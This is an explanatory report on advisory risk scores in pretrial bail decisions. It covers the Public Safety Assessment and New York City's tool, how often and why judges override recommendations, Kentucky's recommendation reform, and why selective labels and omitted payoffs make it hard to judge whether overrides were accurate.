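# Advisory risk scores and human overrides: accuracy, outcomes and fairness

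## What are advisory risk tools, and what counts as an override?

An advisory risk tool is a scoring or prediction system whose output a human decision-maker may lawfully reject. Courts, child-protection agencies, hospitals, employers and lenders use them. The tool produces a risk score, which estimates how likely a stated event is and can be a probability, a point total or a band. A rulebook often links the score to a recommended action. An override is a final decision that is harsher or more lenient than the recommendation. The adherence rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation.

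Researchers have studied overrides most closely in pretrial release in the United States. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and under what conditions. Many courts give the judge the results of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed in 2013.

### One case, from record to hearing

The PSA uses nine factors: the defendant's age, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time of arrest, earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, missed court hearings in the past two years, older missed hearings, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. It does not use race or gender. The tool produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

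Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the national initiative that supports courts using the tool, includes the point tables. In an invented example, police arrest a 30-year-old man for theft. He has one charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction, and he missed two hearings in the past two years and one before that. For failure to appear, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction, 4 for the two recent absences and 1 for the older one. The total is 7, the maximum, which converts to a score of 6. For a new arrest, he gets 3 points for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the recent absences. The total is 6 out of 13, which converts to a score of 4. His violence total is 2 out of 7, so he does not get the violence flag, which starts at 4.

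The PSA is simple, like most risk tools in use. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most deployed tools use older actuarial statistics rather than machine learning. The PSA's weights appear to come from a logistic regression, with the results rounded to whole numbers. They could identify only one working machine-learning system, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Simulations give mixed evidence on whether machine learning would predict crime better, perhaps because the inputs are few and simple, such as age, criminal record and pending charges.

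A court needs a rulebook to turn the man's scores, 6 for failure to appear and 4 for new arrest, into a recommendation, and rulebooks differ. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), a 6 on either scale leads to "No Release Recommended" if the charge is serious enough for detention to be lawful. Under the matrix of Tuolumne County, California (2024), the same pair of scores leads to release with monthly in-person check-ins. The Tuolumne matrix also prints the success rate for each score, taken from the places where researchers built and tested the PSA: 65% of people with his failure-to-appear score attend court, and 68% of people with his new-arrest score stay free of arrest. Near a cut-off, a small fact can change the recommendation. Without the one old missed hearing, the man's failure-to-appear score would be 5, and New Jersey's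 framework would recommend release with fortnightly contact.

The score, the threshold and the recommendation are therefore separate. The score is an estimate of behaviour, which research can show to be wrong. The threshold is a choice about how much risk to accept. Verbal labels also depend on thresholds. Kentucky, for example, requires risk levels such as low, moderate and high in addition to the PSA's numbers, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019). The recommendation comes from a rulebook, which can include rules based on the charge as well as thresholds. A 30-year-old with no record who is charged with murder gets the lowest possible score on both scales and no violence flag, yet New Jersey's framework recommends against release because of the charge alone. A judge who released that defendant would depart from the recommendation even though the decision was consistent with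 the score.

Recommendations can also change while the tool stays the same. A June 2022 state law required New Jersey's pretrial staff to recommend no release for certain gun charges, and New Jersey Courts (2022) revised the framework to match. The same decision in the same kind of case could therefore count as adherence before the change and an override after it.

The last step is the hearing, which *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes for Dane County, Wisconsin. On an average day, two assessors searched state and national records for 15 to 30 defendants, entered the nine factors and printed the results. A hearing typically lasted three to seven minutes. The commissioner, the judicial officer in charge, read the printout alongside the charges and the police affidavit. A prosecutor spoke, then a public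 defender, who might bring up the defendant's job, family or years in the county. The commissioner then chose between a signature bond, which requires no money up front, and a cash bond.

Jason Hanson, the commissioner who heard most of these cases, told the researchers that he looked first at the failure-to-appear score and the missed hearings behind it, then checked for a pending case, and then looked at the new-arrest score. He gave little weight to the violence flag, which he thought too coarse, and paid less attention to the recommendation, which he suspected came from a debate about community standards. He also called the system the best tool he had, so a count of his overrides would make him look more sceptical of it than he was.

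### Three sources of disagreement

Suppose a New Jersey judge releases the man with the scores of 6 and 4. At least three different things could have happened.

The judge may have a higher threshold than the rulebook. She accepts that about a third of such defendants miss court but thinks this is too few to justify jail. Outcome data can't prove either threshold wrong, because the choice between them depends on how many days of detention are justified to prevent a missed hearing. If this were the only source of overrides, her decisions would still line up with the scores, because she would jail everyone above her higher cut-off and release everyone below it.

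She may instead rank people differently than the tool does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), where X stands for the recorded inputs, and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). U is the judge's private information, meaning facts about the case that are missing from the data, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. These facts may or may not predict anything. ε is noise, such as fatigue, demeanour or a vivid but irrelevant detail. A judge who thinks a defendant is safer than others with a score of 6, because he has since found steady work, is making her own prediction, and predictions of that kind can in principle be checked against outcomes. But the judge encounters U and ε in the same hearing and may not be able to tell them apart.

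The judge may also weigh things other than risk. Wisconsin's bail statute lists the gravity of the offence and the potential penalty among the factors to consider, and sentencing judges weigh retribution and deterrence. A judge may also be concerned about a different risk from the one the tool measures. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* points out that people facing domestic-violence charges receive scores for the general likelihood of any new offence or any violent one. A judge worried about one particular victim is predicting a different event from the ones these scores cover.

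The rulebook recommends detention when f(X) is above a threshold t, while the judge detains when g(X, U, ε) plus some weight for other aims is above her own threshold. Any of these terms can produce an override, and the decision alone does not show which one did, though patterns across many cases give some evidence. In the Dane County cases where the commissioner had the printout, 17% of defendants with the highest failure-to-appear score received a signature bond, and 11% of those with the lowest score received a cash bond. No single cut-off on that score could produce both figures, so a stricter or milder threshold cannot fully explain the overrides. Private information, noise, the seriousness of the charge or the other scores on the printout could also have played a part.

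### Whose departure, and from what?

The number of overrides also depends on which recommendation the judge's decision is compared with. In Tuolumne County, pretrial staff may raise a defendant's release level by one because of the circumstances of the offence, regardless of the score. If the judge adopts the higher level, a study that compares her decision with the staff's report would count it as adherence, while one that compares it with the matrix would count it as a harsher override, even though staff made the change. In this report, an override means a departure by the final decision-maker unless the text names staff.

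New Jersey's framework automatically raises the recommendation by a step for certain violent or weapons charges. This is not an override, because nobody exercises discretion. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises against such "bump-ups" on the ground that they undermine the tool's research basis. It also holds that no matrix should recommend detention. Since 2018 the PSA's sponsors have offered courts a matrix of release conditions, for use only after a judge has decided on release. New Jersey's framework of November 2024 still includes recommendations to detain. This difference affects comparisons of override rates, because a judge who jails a defendant in New Jersey may be contradicting the recommendation, while a judge who does so in a county with the newer kind of matrix is making a decision that the matrix does not cover.

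Unclear wording can also make it hard to tell whether a decision is an override. The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (2017) considered a trial judge's refusal to detain a defendant. The recommendation in use at the time was detention or else release on stringent conditions. Court administrators later explained in a memorandum that detention was the preferred option and release the fallback. Before that, a judge could have chosen release and believed she was following the recommendation.

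### How well do the tools predict?

A false positive means acting against someone who would have caused no harm, and a false negative means failing to act against someone who then causes harm. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) apply these terms to bail in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They count cash bail as a false positive if the person would have committed no new crime on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a false negative if police then arrest the person again.

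The invented figures below describe 1,000 released defendants, 200 of whom miss court. The last two columns show the errors that would result if a rule detained everyone in that row's band or a higher one.

| Risk band | People | Missed court | Attended | Share who missed | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 50 | 450 | 10% | 800 | 0 |
| Medium | 300 | 75 | 225 | 25% | 350 | 50 |
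| High | 200 | 75 | 125 | 37.5% | 125 | 125 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium prevents 75 missed hearings and jails 225 more people who would have attended. Whether that is a good trade is a question of values. The share of correct predictions, the simplest measure of performance, can't settle it and can mislead. A rule that detains only the high band is correct for 750 of 1,000 people, but a rule that detains nobody is correct for 800.

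Researchers therefore prefer measures that do not depend on a threshold, usually the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Pairing each of the 200 absentees in the table with each of the 800 attenders gives an AUC of 0.68.

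Calibration is the match between predicted and actual rates. If the tool's stated risks for the three bands were 10%, 25% and 37.5%, it would be perfectly calibrated here. In a county where everyone was half as likely to miss court, the tool could still rank defendants just as well, but every stated risk would be twice the true one. This matters for overrides because a judge who releases more people than the rulebook recommends may simply know that local defendants turn up. According to the PSA's guidance, a court adopting the tool does not yet know its own success rates. In the meantime, it may borrow percentages from elsewhere, as Tuolumne did. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies report calibration.

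There is more evidence on ranking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, which found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Sentencing tools did about as well in a 2022 review by Fazel and colleagues, with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. The pretrial tools are clearly better than chance, but if you pair a person who had the predicted outcome with one who did not, they rank the two in the wrong order in roughly 27 to 36 of every 100 pairs. A well-informed judge could do better in particular cases, though these AUCs are not evidence that any judge does.

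A newer local study, Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), is less favourable. It rated the PSA's new-arrest score "fair" and its failure-to-appear score "poor". The failure-to-appear score did not separate people at lower risk of missing court from those at higher risk. Both scores predicted better for white people than for Native American people. Results from one county cannot overturn a review of many studies, but a judge there would have lost very little information by ignoring the failure-to-appear score.

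All these figures have two limitations. First, arrests are an imperfect record of crime, because many offences go unreported and police effort varies from place to place. Missed hearings are easier to count. Second, no one can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which is known as the selective labels problem.

### Three separate questions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the research into three questions. The first is whether a tool predicts outcomes, which researchers test by comparing its scores with what happened, for example with the AUC. The second is whether the tool predicts better than people, which requires comparing the tool alone with a human alone. The third is whether people decide better with the tool, which requires comparing a human alone with a human who has the tool. Overrides are part of this third question because the tool can change outcomes only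 through the decisions people make after reading its score.

Whether a tool predicts risk well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether it improves their decisions are separate questions. A tool may rank defendants by risk much better than chance and still be no more accurate than the judges in that court. Even if it is more accurate on average, it may change nothing because judges disregard it in the cases where it would have corrected them. A tool that is less accurate than the judges on average may still help if they follow it where their own judgment is weakest.

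## How often are recommendations overridden, and why?

Override rates vary too much by court, charge and direction of the override for a single figure to describe them. The largest recent count comes from New York City. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 arraignments (defendants' first court appearances after arrest) from 2021 to 2023.

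### New York City's arraignments

Staff from the city's Criminal Justice Agency interview defendants in the courthouse cells, check their records and score seven items. The total runs from 0 to 25, and a higher score means a better chance of attending court, the reverse of the PSA. The judge, the prosecutor and the defence all receive the score with one of three recommendations: release on recognizance (without bail or supervision), consider all options, or do not release on recognizance. A score of 19 or more always leads to a recommendation of release on recognizance. For scores from 12 to 18, the recommendation depends partly on the charge, and the rules are strictest for violent felonies.

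The tool predicts only whether a person will attend every court date, not whether they will be arrested again. This fits New York law, which ties bail to the defendant's return to court and does not let judges detain people because they seem dangerous. In cases from 2022 and 2023, the tool had an AUC of 0.796, above the range that Desmarais and colleagues found for pretrial tools.

The tool recommended unconditional release in 88% of all cases, and judges granted it in 63%. The gap was much wider for felonies.

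| Charge | Tool recommended unconditional release | Judges granted it (all cases) | Judges granted it when the tool recommended it | Judges withheld it when the tool recommended against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 78% | 83% | 75% |

The last two columns are adherence rates. For violent felonies, judges overrode 70% of the recommendations to release and 4% of the recommendations against release (0 to 3% outside the Bronx). Judges in the same courtrooms can therefore override recommendations very often or almost never, depending on whether the recommendation is for or against release.

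Judges' decisions almost always matched the harsher recommendations, but judges may have reached those decisions without deferring to the tool. A judge who rarely releases people on violent felony charges would match those recommendations without reading them. Goh and colleagues could not tell whether judges had looked at the recommendation in any given case, so their figures count any decision that differed from the recommendation as an override, whether or not the judge intended one.

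In many overrides, judges ordered supervised release rather than bail or detention. When the tool recommended unconditional release in a violent felony case, judges granted it 30% of the time, ordered supervised release 29% of the time, and set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time. The report's regression covers 34,726 such cases, so judges set bail or ordered detention in about 14,000 of them.

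A stricter threshold explains part of this pattern. In violent felony cases with a recommendation to release, judges granted unconditional release to 39% of people with the top score of 25, 29% of those with 23 or 24, and 17% of those with 19 to 22. But among people with the top score, the rate was 71% for nonviolent felonies and 95% for misdemeanors. A judge who accepted the scores and cared only about attendance would have treated people with the top score alike, whatever the charge.

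Judges clearly gave weight to the charge itself. When the tool recommended unconditional release, they granted it in 48% of assault cases but only 11% of firearm and weapons cases. Yet released defendants charged with violent felonies are more likely than others to return to court, even after researchers adjust for other factors. An earlier study by the same institute also linked felony weapons charges to better court attendance.

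Goh and colleagues conclude that judges impose more supervision and detention than attendance requires. Their best evidence is that 96% of released people with the top score of 25 attended every hearing. Attendance is observed only for people who were released (the selective labels problem), so the true rate for everyone with that score could be lower. It would have to be much lower to justify the 61% override rate in violent felony cases on attendance grounds alone.

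### Boroughs, years and race

For nonviolent felonies, judges followed recommendations to release in 39% to 43% of cases in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island, 58% in Brooklyn and 72% in the Bronx. Differences in the mix of cases do not fully explain this variation. Across all charges, Bronx judges were 11 percentage points more likely than Staten Island judges to follow a recommendation to release, and Brooklyn judges were 9 points more likely, after adjustment for charges, criminal history, demographics and year.

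Bronx judges release more people than judges in other boroughs, and since the tool usually recommends release, this raises their adherence rate. It doesn't show that they trust the tool more, because they also overrode it more often when it recommended against release. In nonviolent felony cases of that kind, Bronx judges released a third of defendants on recognizance, compared with 3% to 9% in the other boroughs. Violent felonies are an exception, as judges followed only 27% of release recommendations in the Bronx and no more than 33% in any borough. District attorneys' policies may explain some of the differences between boroughs, but the study could not isolate their effect. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that individual judges in Kentucky and Virginia also varied very widely in how closely they followed their states' tools.

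Adherence in New York has fallen since the current version of the tool was introduced in late 2019. Before the pandemic reached the city's courts in March 2020, judges granted unconditional release in 44% of the violent felony cases where the tool recommended it. That share fell to 33% by the last quarter of 2020 and was 30% in 2023. Citywide changes between 2021 and 2023 were small, and the largest was a drop from 54% to 50% for nonviolent felonies. Adherence fell much more in Queens over that period, from 38% to 27% for violent felonies and from 50% to 40% for nonviolent ones. In Staten Island, it rose from 26% to 35% for violent felonies.

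The recommendations hardly differed by race. In violent felony cases, the tool recommended unconditional release for 78% of Black defendants, 78% of Hispanic defendants and 77% of white defendants. When it did, judges granted release to 26% of Black, 32% of Hispanic and 43% of white defendants, and set bail or ordered detention for 44%, 39% and 29% respectively. Adjusting for other recorded factors reduced the Black-white gap in release from 17 points to 9, and the gap in bail or detention from 15 points to 6.

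Goh and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to double counting. Judges departed from the recommendation more often when a defendant had earlier warrants or convictions, or no stable address, although the score already includes criminal history and housing. If judges were trying to predict attendance, this is a mistake, and it most affects groups in which these characteristics are more common. If they had another aim, it may not be a mistake, but its effect on the gap is the same. The remaining 9 points are harder to interpret because the data contained only broad categories of charge. They could reflect differences between cases that the researchers could not see, racial bias, or both.

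### What judges give as their reasons

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges between July 2022 and July 2023 to find out why they depart from recommendations. The judges worked in four large urban courts, which used different tools, and made up 44% of all the judges assigned to pretrial hearings there. He also spent 50 hours observing one of the courts. Most of the judges used the scores selectively, citing a score when it supported a decision and setting it aside when it did not.

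People do not always describe their own decisions accurately. In a 2019 national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, cited by Esthappan, 79% of judges said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations. New York's misdemeanor figures are consistent with that claim, but its felony figures are not. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what judges consider than of how much each reason affects their decisions.

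Judges often mentioned facts that the tools omit. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, listed juvenile records, victims and weapons. She was especially worried about extended magazines, which let a gun fire more rounds before reloading. Months later, Esthappan watched her decide six cases in thirty minutes, following a standard script. In the seventh, the defendant had an extended magazine and a low risk score. Judge Garcia interrupted the public defender, who was arguing for release based on the score, and ordered detention.

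She also overrode the tool to be more lenient. She gave the example of a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, whose long record led to a high score and a recommendation for maximum conditions or electronic monitoring. In both cases she knew something about the offence that the score did not reflect. New York's experience with weapons charges suggests that such facts can strongly influence judges without predicting missed hearings. They might still predict violence, which New York's tool does not measure.

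**Other lawful aims.** Judges in all four courts said they had a duty both to impose the least restrictive conditions and to protect the public. The services available affect how judges balance the two. Judge Davis said her county had no mental health clinic and nowhere for homeless people to go, and that she used restrictive measures more often than she wanted to. Two judges with identical predictions could reasonably decide differently if only one had a treatment programme to offer.

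New York's law makes return to court the purpose of bail but also lists factors that judges must consider, some of which may have no connection to attendance. In 2022 the legislature extended three of these factors to all cases: past violations of protection orders, a history of using or possessing firearms, and whether the current allegations involve serious harm. A judge who gives weight to a gun history follows the list but departs from the estimate of attendance. Goh and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between the law's purpose and its list of factors but think the purpose should prevail.

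Some judges distrusted the inputs. Judge Williams pointed out that her county's tool relied partly on what defendants said about themselves, and that the full criminal record was not always available in time. She also worried that points for unemployment or not finishing school would raise the scores of some populations without showing that anyone was dangerous. She found the score most useful when it was very high or very low.

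Judges may also distrust risk scores because they see them as a threat to their status. In earlier fieldwork that Esthappan discusses, Christin (2017) found judges who saw scores as a way to monitor them and erode their professional skill, and who effectively ignored them. The judges Esthappan interviewed were mostly less hostile. Judge Miller advised following the tool for anyone a judge already meant to release, because he considered its data more accurate than instinct. For other defendants, he compared the tool to a lane marking that a driver sometimes has to cross. A judge who works this way follows the tool mainly when it already agrees with him.

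**Workload.** The hearings lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, and court staff most often reported a length of five minutes. Judges said this time pressure made them rely on the score more. Judge Brown normally looked for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agreed with it, but when he came into court unprepared, he turned straight to the number. A heavy caseload may therefore reduce overrides, including ones that closer reading would have justified. It may also leave some judges with no time to look at the score. It is unclear from the interviews which effect is larger.

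**Fear of blame** can lead judges to override recommendations to release people. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can see it when a judge jails someone who would have caused no harm. Judge Jones described releasing a person who then hurts someone as a judge's worst nightmare. In the southern court, where judges stand for reelection, they spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid decisions that could put them in it the next day.

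This fear especially discourages lenient overrides, because a judge who releases someone against the tool's advice has nobody to share the blame with. A low score, however, can help a judge defend a release. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes cited the risk assessment to justify a release that the victim opposed. In the court Esthappan observed, judges routinely opened hearings by announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided their decisions. When they went against its recommendation, they said they were doing so "despite the" score and commented briefly on the case.

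Judges' decisions, as well as their own accounts, provide evidence of this fear. Esthappan cites a 2023 finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that judges depart from the tool in the harsher direction more often after police arrest an unrelated local defendant, out on release, for a violent crime. That arrest is little or no evidence about the next person in court, but it may remind the judge of the harm that can follow a bad release.

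### A recommendation added to an existing score

If judges fear blame, an official recommendation to release should make them more lenient even when it contains no new information about the defendant. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tests this with a change in Kentucky law. Courts usually introduce scores and recommendations together, which makes it impossible to separate their effects, but Kentucky already had a score when its legislature added a recommendation in June 2011.

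The state's tool at the time, which predated the PSA, asked 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. For example, a pending case added 7 points and a previous felony conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer called a judge, described the case and could report the risk level but not the points. The judge decided in a few minutes whether to require money for release.

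The new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of cases. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The score calculation did not change. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

Before the law, judges granted release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. The law's recommendation raised that rate by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 50%, relative to high-risk cases, for which judges received no new recommendation. Judges still overrode the recommendation and required money bail in about half of the cases where it applied.

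The comparison of all low- and moderate-risk cases with all high-risk ones is broad, so Albright also compares defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Defendants with 13 points pose almost the same risk as those with 14, but only those with 13 received the recommendation. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. The recommendation does not explain the whole gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves about 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who received lenient bail.

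Some of the 6.2 points could come from judges hearing the word "moderate" for the first time, because they could decide without hearing the risk level until the new law made it compulsory in June 2011. Albright estimates how often judges already used risk levels before the law by looking at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The label changed the rate of lenient bail there by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio, 0.8, implies that judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases.

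The true effect of the recommendation is then 6.2 points minus one-fifth of the effect of the label at the upper cut-off. That label effect is at most about 8.1 points, which is the 6.5-point gap before the law divided by 0.8. The recommendation therefore raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%. This calculation assumes that judges consulted the risk level equally often at both cut-offs and that those who began using it later responded to it as the others did. The estimates from before the law are also imprecise because the data cover less than three months.

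As a simpler check, Albright looks only at people arrested for misdemeanors who scored zero, because a judge could see they were low risk without a label. Lenient bail became more common for them too, rising 14 to 15 percentage points from 66%.

### Why a recommendation might lower the cost of a mistake

Albright explains these results with a model of the judge's choice. The judge requires money when

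p(misconduct) × c(misconduct) > p(detention) × c(detention).

Here p(misconduct) is the chance that the defendant misses court or is arrested again after lenient bail, and c(misconduct) is the damage that would do to the judge's reputation. The other side multiplies the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail by the damage that detention would do to the judge's reputation. The model includes no other consequences for the judge.

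Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of misconduct is 20% and that misconduct would bring the judge 3 units of blame. Money bail has a 50% chance of leading to detention, which the judge weighs as 1 unit. Misconduct then has an expected weight of 0.6 and detention 0.5, so the judge requires money bail. If the legislature recommends lenient bail, the judge can point to the recommendation when something goes wrong, and the blame falls from 3 units to 2. The expected weight of misconduct drops to 0.4, so the judge releases the defendant without money bail, although the prediction of misconduct has not changed. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that some of the blame for a lenient choice may pass to the legislature.

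The results are strong evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges about risk. They are weaker evidence for the role of blame, which Albright did not measure. The direct evidence Albright gives about blame is anecdotal. It includes New York judges who said in court that the law had forced them to release people, and a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they felt a duty to respect the legislature's wishes, or because releasing someone was now slightly easier than giving a reason not to. These explanations could all be partly true. The effect may also have weakened over time, since a 2018 study by Stevenson found that Kentucky judges' use of the tool rose sharply and then faded.

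The size of the effect and the findings on race differ between versions of the paper. McKay's article and the March 2024 version (Albright, 2024) give the increase near the cut-off as 50%, while the April 2025 version gives 30% to 40%. In the 2024 version, Albright also reported that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The two groups had received lenient bail at similar rates before the law. Most of the difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Once Albright allowed for each judge's response, the racial difference shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

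The April 2025 version omits this analysis and uses race only as a control variable. It neither withdraws the result nor explains the omission. Stevenson's earlier study of the same reform found a similar pattern, in which judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient, so the 2024 draft is not the only evidence for the finding.

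## Why is the accuracy of an override hard to measure?

A judge's reasons for overriding a tool do not show whether the override was right. To check that, researchers need to know what would have happened if the judge had followed the recommendation. When a judge jails someone the tool recommended releasing, researchers cannot observe the outcome of release, such as whether the person would have missed a hearing. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name, in which the "label" is the outcome.

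### A worked example

Suppose a tool recommends release for 800 defendants. The judge releases 600 of them and detains the other 200. Police later rearrest 90 of the 600, or 15%. That figure doesn't show what the rearrest rate would have been if the judge had released all 800.

The rearrest rate for all 800 people depends on the share of the 200 detained people whom police would have rearrested had they been released. If that share is q, the rate is (90 + 200q) / 800.

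| Assumption about the 200 detained people | Rearrests among them if released | Rate for all 800 | Detained needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None would have a rearrest | 0 | 11.25% | 200 |
| They resemble the people released (15%) | 30 | 15% | 170 |
| They are riskier (40%) | 80 | 21.25% | 120 |
| All would have a rearrest | 200 | 36.25% | 0 |

The court's records would be the same whether the judge chose well or no better than chance. She did no better than chance if the 200 people she detained were as likely to be rearrested as those she released. But if 40% of the detained people would have been rearrested, she picked out people with more than twice the risk of those she released.

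The lowest and highest rates, 11.25% and 36.25%, are assumption-free bounds. They are 25 percentage points apart because the judge overrode 25% of the recommendations to release (200 of 800). More cases would not narrow the gap if she kept overriding at the same rate. In New York's violent felony cases, judges withheld unconditional release from 70% of the people the tool recommended for it. Assumption-free bounds on the court attendance rate if everyone recommended had been released unconditionally would therefore be 70 points apart.

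A detained defendant's record shows no misconduct, however risky the person was, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. An analyst who mistakenly counts those blank records as good behaviour will get the lowest figure, 90 out of 800, or 11.25%.

Detained people may be riskier than released people with the same criminal history, age and charge, because judges also have information that isn't in the records. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) gives the example of demeanour. If judges release defendants who seem responsible, and those defendants really are more likely to come to court, then assuming that the detained people would have behaved like the released ones underestimates their risk.

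The error can also go the other way. A judge may detain people because of something that alarms her but is linked to lower risk, as violent felony charges were linked to better court attendance in New York. The detained group is then safer than the released one. A simple comparison may therefore favour either the tool or the judge.

According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), standard statistical corrections often fail even when the records contain everything that matters. For example, if every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, there are no released defendants of that kind to compare with the detained ones.

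### Harsher and more lenient overrides

Missing outcomes are a much bigger problem for harsher overrides than for lenient ones. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes a company he advised that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. The company could check whether a borrower repaid when a loan officer approved an application that the system would have refused, but not when the officer refused one that the system would have approved, because no loan was made.

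The company could see its mistakes when borrowers defaulted and it lost money, but not when it refused people who would have repaid. Those refusals mostly harmed the applicants. An institution that checks only its own records will therefore learn more about the errors that hurt it than about those that hurt the people it turns away.

Adding 200 defendants to the worked example shows how this affects a comparison of judge and tool. The tool recommends detaining all 200. The judge releases 50 of them, and police rearrest 20 of those. In those 50 cases the tool was right about 20 people and the judge about 30, so she made 10 fewer errors. We still can't tell whether she chose the safest 50, because nobody knows how the other 150 would have behaved if released.

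There is no such count for the 200 harsher overrides. In each one, either the judge was right and the tool was wrong, or the reverse. So over all 1,000 cases, the judge may have made anywhere from 210 fewer errors than the tool to 190 more.

This calculation weights both kinds of error equally. If one needless detention counts as ℓ times as bad as one harmful release, the width of the bounds is (1 + ℓ) times the share of all cases in which the tool would release and the human does not. D'Amour derives this formula from Ben-Michael and colleagues. With 200 such cases in 1,000, the width is 0.4, or 400 errors per 1,000 cases, when ℓ is 1, and 0.3 when ℓ is one half.

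Bounds are therefore more useful in some courts than in others. In Dane County, when the PSA's recommendation differed from the judge's decision, the recommendation was usually harsher, so researchers could observe what happened after most disagreements. Researchers could observe much less in a court where judges mainly override recommendations to release.

### How wide the bounds are in practice

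Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the tool would have produced while releasing the same share of defendants. Without an assumption about how detained defendants would have behaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anything from 0% to 98%. It is 98% if every detained defendant would have behaved well, because the people the tool would have released then look very safe, and 0% if every detained defendant would have misbehaved.

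Neither extreme is plausible, but any narrower range must come from the study's design and assumptions. The design can narrow the range a good deal if different decision-makers receive similar cases. Suppose a second judge receives another 800 people whom the tool recommends for release, with the same mix of risk as the original 800. She releases 560, of whom 30 are rearrested and 530 are not. The first judge's cases imply that at least 90 people in such a group would be rearrested if released, and the second judge's imply that at least 530 would not. The highest possible rearrest rate for the group therefore falls from 36.25% to 33.75%, or 270 out of 800.

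D'Amour explains why researchers cannot narrow the range further by adding together everyone either judge released. Each defendant appears before only one of the judges, so nobody knows how many people both would have released.

The alternative is to accept stronger assumptions. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that several earlier methods assumed that no unrecorded factor influenced both the human's decision and the outcome. The method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still gives a range of answers when it allows for judges' private information. It gives a single figure only if the recorded facts account for any link between release and risk, and every kind of defendant has some chance of release. The first condition is especially hard to defend in a study of overrides,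 because a judge's extra knowledge is the main argument for letting her override the tool.

### Omitted payoffs

Even complete outcome data would not show whether an override was a mistake if the judge had a goal that the risk score does not measure. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem.

Suppose a judge and a tool each release 100 people from similar groups. Of the people the tool releases, 20 miss court and 4 commit a violent crime. Of those the judge releases, 26 miss court and 1 commits a violent crime. A study that counts all misconduct equally would rate the judge as less accurate, with 27 failures to the tool's 24. But if she was mainly trying to prevent violence, she did better than the tool.

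Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who seems less skilled may simply care more about new crimes than about missed hearings. Researchers can test this by repeating the comparison for each kind of misconduct. That test doesn't work for aims that involve no prediction. A judge who imposes a longer sentence because the offence was grave has made no forecast, so the offender's later behaviour can't show that she was wrong.

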